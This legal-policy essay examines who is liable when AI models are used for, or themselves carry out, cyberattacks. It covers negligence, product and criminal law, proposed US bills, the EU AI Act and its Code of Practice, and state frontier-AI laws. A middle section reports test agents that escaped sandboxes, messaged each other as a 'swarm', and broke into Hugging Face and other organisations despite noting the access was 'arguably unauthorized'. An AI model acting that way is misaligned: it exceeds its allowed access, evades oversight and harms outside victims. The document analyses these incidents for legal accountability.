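Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Misuse does not fit the first condition well, because the criminal is not taking reasonable care. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to sellers of dangerous goods. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a gunmaker, Oregon's highest court said the danger must come from the activity itself, not from improper use.

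AI models are also widely used, which can weaken the case for strict liability, as it did for aviation. Porcaro admits that a claim would not be a "slam-dunk", since the rule traditionally covers physical harm and not financial loss or stolen data. Much of the hospital's loss could therefore go uncompensated under strict liability too. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

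A malfunction fits the rule better. Porcaro's main example is the OpenAI test in which models broke into other companies' systems without any criminal telling them to. The law professor Anat Lior's example is a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court could reasonably infer fault from that without examining the software. It can't infer as much when a model helps a criminal who has shown it a forged contract. The model may have worked exactly as its careful designers intended, because genuine security testers need the same help.

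Still, a hosted model, unlike a gun, stays under its maker's control during the crime. A legislature could therefore apply strict liability only when a hosted model carries out a break-in itself, not when it merely teaches or advises. But the provider would have to pay whenever a customer lied convincingly about having permission, so it would probably charge more for security testing or refuse to do it. Careful identity checks would reduce this problem but not remove it, because attackers have stolen customers' keys.

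A Rhode Island bill described in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) would make developers liable to injured non-users if a model did something that would count as negligence or intentional wrongdoing by a human, even if the developer had been careful. A court would presume that the model had the necessary state of mind unless the developer rebutted this. The forged contract would be a hard case because a human tester who believed it was real might not have intended anything unlawful. The commentary opposes relying heavily on tort law for now, because experts still disagree about safety practices and judges may lack the expertise to choose between them.

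### Is the model a defective product?

The hospital could also claim that the model was a defective product. Businesses that sell or distribute defective products are liable for the injuries and property damage the defects cause. But courts often judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits, much as they would in a negligence case. California's rules can help the hospital, because once it shows that the design was a substantial factor in its harm, the provider has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

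Courts disagree about whether software is a product. The judge in *Garcia* treated a chatbot as one, and a Missouri appeals court did the same with Lyft's ride-hailing app in 2025. In California, a federal judge allowed product liability claims about some social media features, while a state judge rejected product claims but let negligence claims continue.

Product law would suit a complaint that a provider sold a model with filters so weak that a well-known jailbreak bypassed them. It suits a complaint that the provider left an alert unread less well, because reading alerts is something the company does, not part of the model's design. Ramakrishnan worries that jurors who focus on the finished product may give too little weight to how the company tested and monitored it.

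Product law does not cover some cases. If thieves steal a model's weights from a careless developer, the developer has not sold or distributed anything. The same is true when a developer uses a model internally, or gives it to an outside tester without checking whether the tester is trustworthy. It is less certain whether product law covers free open-weight releases, because courts might count one as commercial if it helps the developer's business.

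In other cases product law may make too many parties liable, because it can apply to everyone who distributes a defective product. The small firm that sells website checks might have to pay for a defect in Claude that it could neither see nor fix. Ramakrishnan accepts that product liability for AI might be worthwhile, but only in addition to negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* describes the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue developers based on product-liability principles.

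### Proposals for criminal liability

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made their access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). They can often prove this about a customer who uses a model to attack a hospital, but rarely about the model's provider. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that companies whose agents have repeatedly hacked outsiders can no longer claim ignorance. That may be true when the companies are running their own tests, but a provider can know that its model can hack without knowing that a particular customer is using it against a hospital.

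Slabe proposes an offence modelled on a 2023 British law under which a large organisation can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions to stop the system causing or "materially assisting" such harm. That wording seems to cover cases where the system helps a criminal customer as well as cases where it malfunctions.

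Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's strict liability for compensating victims, but thinks a criminal conviction should require fault, because convicting a company that had done everything right would make convictions mean less. He also rejects Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat a company's AI systems like employees, partly because the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were. Under Slabe's own proposal, the company must produce the evidence about its safeguards. Civil courts could adopt the same burden of proof, which would help victims who cannot inspect those safeguards without making careful providers pay.

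On September 30, 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its Republican chair, Josh Hawley, wanted companies to answer for reckless products that shut down a hospital emergency room or a bank, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, and warned that having to prove intent could limit the use of criminal law. Most other Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, President Trump had met AI executives who signed safety commitments, which he called "morally binding".

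By October 1, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Under the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, an operator would be liable if it knowingly let an agent recklessly cause damage by hacking, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

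For developers, this is closer to negligence than to the strict liability Ohm wanted. Every leading provider knows its models can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. But the penalties would be much harsher than in an ordinary negligence case, and Murphy said executives could go to jail. Prosecutors might therefore use the law only in extreme cases, and civil claims under it could matter more to victims.

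Senate leaders were negotiating a "duty of care" for AI developers. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks", and that the government might gain the power to block some releases. An ordinary attack on one hospital might not count as catastrophic. According to Reuters, Trump suggested on September 14 that he would not sign new AI rules, because he thought the government already had enough power over technology companies.

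In October the House Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described it as draft legislation. Any of these bills that do not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

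## Who answers when a model attacks without being told to?

The imagined hospital had trouble suing because a criminal stood between the provider and the harm. No criminal was involved when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had chosen the task, supplied the computers and switched off some safeguards, but nobody there told the models to attack another company.

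### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some may have no known solution.

OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that stop its public models from pursuing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to know what the models could do. It relied instead on isolation, running the models as agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal store that was connected to the internet, and they found ways to send their own requests through it.

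They also used the store to leave each other messages. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on it shared discoveries and login details and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". Those stuck on a task began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They got into Hugging Face by using credentials that its users had exposed online and exploiting previously unreported flaws.

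Some agents expressed doubts about the attack in their recorded reasoning. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" but added that the goal was a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Most already had the hidden text, but many kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it.

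*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with the tests. But they also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, code and cloud services, so an agent with a different goal could have done far more damage.

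OpenAI's timeline shows how much the company could have known beforehand:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for each other, then reached the internet | One team saw both kinds of activity in late May |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the software store until it failed | Opened a security incident, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the store |
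| July 8 | Found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board | Had restarted its hacking tests |
| July 9–13 | Attacked Hugging Face by way of another company's customer | Did not detect the attack |
| July 19 | Took control of a research cluster at OpenAI | Received an alert about unusual use of credentials and began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | Connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

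Of these events, the sighting in late May reflects worst on OpenAI. The company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Rebuilding the store wiped the board by accident. If someone had connected the two events, OpenAI could have paused the tests until the store had no route to the internet, which would probably have meant a short delay.

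### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation, the earliest in April. The cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had given the models a fictional scenario and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models broke in using basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Two of the victims had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

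Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Uren's *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (2026). Meta has disclosed a similar incident. According to later disclosures, OpenAI's agents also reached beyond Hugging Face to government websites, including an Australian Medicare portal.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When institute staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. Responsibility is harder to assign here because a government body ran the test on a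 model Anthropic supplied.

### Hacking laws look for a guilty mind

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A prosecutor would have had a strong case against an OpenAI employee who did what the agents did. But nobody can charge an agent with a crime, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. No court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion, as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's client briefing.

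Cohen and colleagues argue that a company might be reckless under one provision of the Act if it gave a very capable model hacking tasks, disabled its safeguards and left it some connection to the internet. This is difficult to argue because the provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. Recklessness about the damage does not remove the need to show that the access was intentional.

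Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and how its experiment differs from the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to keep its agents away from them.

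Prosecutors might try to prove wilful blindness instead. They would have to show that somebody at OpenAI believed the agents were very probably getting into outside systems and deliberately avoided finding out. By OpenAI's account, one team saw the internet access and the people who dealt with the outage did not grasp its importance, which is less culpable than wilful blindness. Courts also disagree about whether a company "knows" something when each of several employees knows only part of it.

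The Act lets victims sue over violations, so Hugging Face could bring its own claim, but it would have to prove the violation, including intent. The Act also rules out claims for negligent design of software, and OpenAI would surely argue that this exclusion covers a badly built sandbox.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order cannot change what prosecutors have to prove in those cases.

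Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises a similar problem, because its basic offence requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, doubts in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the break-in meets this test. The firm says the Act may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly lets loose a system capable of real harm. A new offence could fill this gap, but it would have to leave room for honest security research, which also involves building programs that can do damage.

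Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down why they are reducing safeguards for a test, how they will contain the model and who approved the decision. Such a record could help a company show that it was not reckless, but it could also help a victim if it shows that a manager went ahead despite a warning about the danger.

### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". So in a California case OpenAI could not escape liability by arguing that its agents, rather than the company, attacked Hugging Face.

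The law does not create a new kind of claim or make developers strictly liable. A plaintiff suing for negligence still has to prove a duty, carelessness and a recoverable loss, and a plaintiff relying on a hacking statute still has to prove whatever state of mind that statute requires. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame somebody else. OpenAI, for example, could point to the flaws in Hugging Face's software and to the users who had left their credentials exposed.

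Judges may find it hard to separate the forbidden argument from the permitted ones. A developer cannot argue that it is not responsible because the model acted on its own, but it can argue that it could not have foreseen what the model would do. Both arguments would rest on much the same evidence, namely that the agents did things nobody had asked for or expected. The statute probably matters most when a company has clearly been careless and has no better excuse than that the model acted on its own.

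Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

### A suit from someone other than the victim

A nonprofit's lawsuit may become the first known test of AB 316 against an AI developer over a break-in. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI's company and its foundation in a San Francisco court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on California's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", or harmful code.

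LASST therefore has to prove knowledge. According to Lotz, it alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. Its evidence includes OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to set the agents tasks they could not solve as intended, as well as OpenAI's own report on the incident and an independent one from the research group METR. According to the complaint, the METR report shows that some agents knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". But what an agent "knew" does not prove what any employee knew. AB 316 does not help LASST prove this, because it removes a defence but does not specify whose knowledge counts.

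Another obstacle for LASST is that its own computers weren't hacked. The computer crime statute lets the owner of the affected computers sue, so the natural plaintiff is Hugging Face. LASST instead sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices of all kinds but requires a private plaintiff to have suffered a loss of its own. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the break-in. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided that the staff time went into countering the practice and not into the lawsuit. LASST has given three briefings, and OpenAI may argue that this is too little to count.

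LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios he hoped the whole industry would change how it develops models. An order limited to knowing access might not achieve much, since OpenAI would say it did not know about the access in July either. An order to keep every hacking test off the internet would do more, but a judge might hesitate to write rules for research laboratories.

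OpenAI accepts that the break-in was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". The court had apparently not ruled in the case by early December.

Hugging Face asked OpenAI in July for $100 million worth of computing power but had not sued, The Next Web reported in *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Whitmer believes there are "structural reasons" for not suing. He may mean that companies in the AI business depend on one another too much to sue. A hospital that was attacked would have less reason to avoid suing, but it would know far less than Hugging Face about what had happened.

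### The states investigate

State attorneys general can demand a company's documents before proving anything and without having suffered a loss. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI, saying it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of test until it could show it was able to run one responsibly.

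Their letter argues that OpenAI was "on notice" of the danger. It cites press reports that an agent had left instructions for escaping the company's constraints, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many simultaneous tests. If the documents confirm those reports, they would help any later plaintiff prove carelessness.

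Several states have since gone further:

- Alabama issued a subpoena in August and is investigating whether OpenAI violated its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).
- California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena on October 1, as Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reported.
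- Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on September 28 to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.
- Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, has served a subpoena too, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

Consumer-protection law doesn't fit this situation well. It mostly deals with companies that mislead or mistreat their customers, while Hugging Face's complaint is that OpenAI's agents broke in. A state might have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI made promises about safe testing and did not keep them.

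### Why negligence fits these cases better

A victim of a provider's own test avoids much of the argument over whether the provider owed them a duty. Judges hesitate to hold one party liable for another's crime, but here the provider planned and ran the activity itself. It is closer to a laboratory that lets a dangerous virus escape than to a shop that sells a car to a robber. OpenAI could not object that a duty would force it to investigate millions of customers, because it would only have to control its own experiments.

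Causation is also simpler, because no person directed the attack and the provider therefore cannot argue that the attacker would have switched to another company's model. The provider also has the records. Anthropic could search 141,000 test runs because it had kept them, whereas a customer with zero data retention might leave nothing to search.

OpenAI could still argue that testing dangerous abilities before release protects the public, and that a test with every safeguard on would reveal little about what a model can do. But a company can test a model without safeguards and still isolate it properly. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate". Uren thinks Bessent was treating the break-ins as foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented.

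The rule against recovering purely financial losses could still defeat a claim. Ramakrishnan's proposed exception, in effect a rule for malfunctions, would help claimants because it covers developers that carelessly release agents whose actions would be crimes if a person committed them.

Such a rule should discourage few useful products, because no honest customer wants an agent that breaks into strangers' computers unasked. But it would need some adjustment to cover the 2026 incidents. OpenAI had not released its research model, so a court would have to extend the duty from release to testing. Anthropic had told Claude that the target was part of an exercise, and a human tester who honestly believed that might have committed no crime. A court could avoid this problem by considering only what the agent did and whether the developer had been careful, since the agent's beliefs don't change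 the hacked organisation's losses.

### What providers can now foresee about misuse

Providers already knew that some customers would use their models for hacking. The 2026 tests add evidence that those customers may need to do little themselves. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the break-ins, but in the 2026 tests, OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face themselves, found the flaws and spread through its systems with no human help. This makes it harder for a provider to say it expected criminals to need the skill to do the hard parts of an attack.

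According to LASST's complaint, which quotes OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from a single foothold to control of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. In the imagined hospital case, an employee read the alert a week late, but against an agent this fast, even the next morning could be too late. Reasonable care may therefore come to include software that pauses a suspicious account until a person can look at it.

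A defendant could fairly reply that these tests ran without the usual safeguards. The tests are good evidence of what the models can do, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer can do with the public version. They would count most against a provider that sold lightly guarded access or removed restrictions for customers it had not checked. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. If it is right, a provider will have a better argument that a criminal could have carried out the attack without its model.

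Courts judge care by what a company could have known at the time, so an attack in March 2026 might look less foreseeable than the same attack in October. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to plead ignorance. Some companies may have had evidence of the risk earlier than they realised. Anthropic's records, for example, held evidence of a break-in from April, but the company found it only after another company's accident gave it a reason to look.

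## What do statutes require of providers now?

In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides after an attack whether the provider was careful enough. A statute can specify beforehand what the provider must do, and a government can enforce it even if no victim sues. The European Union and three American states have passed such statutes for the most capable models. But these laws are mainly meant to prevent disasters, so they would do little for the hospital in the earlier example.

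### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, its term for foundation models. It applies to any provider that puts one on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The strictest rules for these models apply only to those with "systemic risk". Such a risk comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the model. The harm might be to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

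The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add models below that threshold, and a provider can try to show that its model does not belong.

Article 53 applies to nearly all general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documents for the Commission's AI Office and explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These rules would help the website-checking firm understand the model it rents, but would do little to stop its users from attacking someone.

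Article 55 matters more to victims, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The security duty protects outsiders indirectly, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the provider monitoring its use.

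The Act does not specify which filters providers must use or how quickly they must close an attacker's account. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to people who deliberately misuse agents. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in courts and schools, but an agent is not high-risk merely because somebody could use it for hacking.

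Riegler and colleagues identify another gap in the Act, which has no clear category for whoever builds the software around a model, even though much of an agent's hacking ability can come from that software. They argue that the duty to assess an agent's abilities should fall on the party that controls the whole system and can foresee what it will do. For the website checker, that could be the small firm as well as Anthropic.

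Providers of models with systemic risk have had these duties since August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand information, test a model and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

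The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on their type. The Commission's new powers over general-purpose models still took effect in August 2026.

### How the Code of Practice deals with hacking

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides much of the missing detail. It is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance with the Act another way. CSET notes that companies that sign the Code have less paperwork and more certainty about what the law requires.

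By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "cyber offence". A sample safety framework based on the Code, from the research group METR (2025), describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The Code's definition includes making such attacks much easier for malicious people, for example by automating the search for software flaws. It therefore covers customers who use a model to hack, even if they direct every step.

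Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. It would have to:

1. Write scenarios showing how criminals might use the model, perhaps against a group of hospitals.
2. Measure the model's hacking abilities, normally with help from independent evaluators.
3. Compare the risk with limits that it set in advance, and hold back the model if the risk is unacceptable.
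4. Adopt safeguards that fit the risk and can withstand attempts to get around them, including jailbreaks.
5. Send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains.
6. Watch for new dangers after release.

The Code gives examples of suitable safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and limiting early access to vetted customers. For monitoring, it suggests analysing logs in ways that protect privacy and rewarding people who report weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI already use several of these measures. But the measures are only examples, and each provider sets its own limits on acceptable risk.

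Gardhouse and colleagues worry that leaving so much to providers could weaken the rules, but CSET argues that the chapter sets a minimum standard well beyond industry practice at the time. The Code probably does most for companies that had few safeguards. It is less clear how much it adds for Anthropic or OpenAI, unless the AI Office is willing to reject a risk limit that a leading company has chosen.

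The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

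In the hospital case, the provider's employee read the alert on the ninth day. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider would have until the fourteenth day to report it to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They might use the report to warn other hospitals, but the criminal had already scrambled this hospital's files on the eighth day. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the provider to contact the victim.

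The Hugging Face break-in fits the category of serious breaches fairly well. But OpenAI could argue that the Act regulates models on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on a research model it never meant to release.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives a hacked organisation no right to compensation, but the revised Product Liability Directive gives some victims that right. The revised directive applies to products that businesses put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a directive from 1985.

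The new European directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but an AI company that publishes a model's weights to promote its business might struggle to qualify for this exemption.

Victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and they need not have bought the product. But they must be human beings. A company or a public body cannot claim for its own losses. People can claim for:

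- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they used it only for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that they did not use for professional purposes

The imagined hospital meets almost none of the directive's conditions. It is an organisation, its files were professional data, and much of its $7 million loss was financial, which the directive does not cover on its own. A patient injured because doctors could not see her records could claim, as could someone whose family photographs the criminal's program destroyed. If a thief copied someone's data without damaging it, that person would have to rely on other law, such as data protection.

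A hacked company would have to sue under the national law of a member state. French law is relatively open to claims for financial loss caused by someone's fault, whereas German law usually requires harm to a specific interest such as property or health. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in such cases.

The injured patient would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. This would probably be the hardest part of her case. Courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. Under the directive's preamble, that includes some misuse, such as by children or distracted machine operators, but a criminal using a forged contract is very different from these examples. Her best argument would be that the public is entitled to expect a model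 to resist a well-known jailbreak.

If she proves a defect, the provider cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the criminal, because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act also contributed to the harm. Its preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security weakness in a product. In the earlier American example, a provider that was 20% responsible might owe only 20% of the loss. Under the directive, it would owe the patient the whole loss and could try to recover some of it from the criminal.

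The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to hand over relevant records, and it must presume a defect if the provider refuses. If the patient shows that a defect is likely, the court can also presume one when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. These rules partly address Weil's concern about opaque models, but a court cannot order a provider to produce records it never kept.

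A provider can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a provider cannot excuse itself by showing that its own staff, or even its rivals, missed a published discovery. For most products, the relevant time is when the product went on sale. But a manufacturer that keeps control of its product also has to keep up with later discoveries.

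A hosted model stays under its provider's control for as long as customers can use it. Suppose a provider releases a model in January, researchers publish a new jailbreak in March, and a criminal uses it in June. The provider could not escape liability by showing that nobody knew about the jailbreak in January. It would have a better argument if the attack happened before anyone could have found the weakness. Some member states may remove this defence for certain products, so even an undiscoverable defect could lead to liability there.

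A customer that substantially changes a model can become a manufacturer as well. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the test for this should match the AI Act's test for becoming a new provider. They add that the original provider is generally not responsible for compliance risks that come only from how someone else applies its model, unless, for example, it failed to warn about known limitations. If the website-checking firm retrained an open-weight model to attack more aggressively, a victim might therefore have a better claim against the firm than against the model's developer.

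### Three American state laws

California passed the first of the American laws, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's database of AI laws has the full text under *California SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

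All three laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The laws do not regulate a business merely for hosting such a model or building it into a product, so the website-checking firm would have no duties under them.

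A large developer has to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them, how it protects its model weights and how it responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It also has to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

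The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
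| Normal deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

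The audits are the biggest addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that California and New York have no comparable requirement. The auditor must know about AI safety, have no financial interest in the developer and see the unredacted documents. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, redacted where necessary, and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

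Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has broadly complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, but they do not have to decide whether its framework is strict enough. A developer that falls short of an ambitious plan could therefore fail an audit that another could pass by following a modest one.

The penalties create a similar problem because they give developers' lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. In all three states, a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published framework, so the state can enforce the promises in it. New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of their approach.

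Even a $3 million penalty is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Bad publicity may matter more, although much of what developers report will stay confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined information about them. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

### Does a customer's cyberattack count?

The opening findings of California's SB 53 mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a possible catastrophic risk and refer to both malicious use and malfunctions. The law's binding definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower. All three states use essentially the same definition, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York versions as identical.

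A risk qualifies only if the model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as theft or extortion if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
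- evade the control of its developer or user

Helping someone make a biological weapon therefore counts even if that person directs every step, but helping someone hack does not. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so a similar attack would probably fall outside the definition no matter how much damage it did.

It is less clear whether the law applies when a criminal tells an agent to steal files from a list of hospitals and then stops watching it. A state could argue that the agent attacked without meaningful supervision, while the developer could argue that the criminal's instructions were a form of supervision. If the state is right, the law covers attacks that a criminal leaves to the agent but not those the criminal watches closely. That distinction is odd, because supervision does not reduce the harm to the hospital. But as agents get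 better at working alone, more of the attacks people order could meet the definition.

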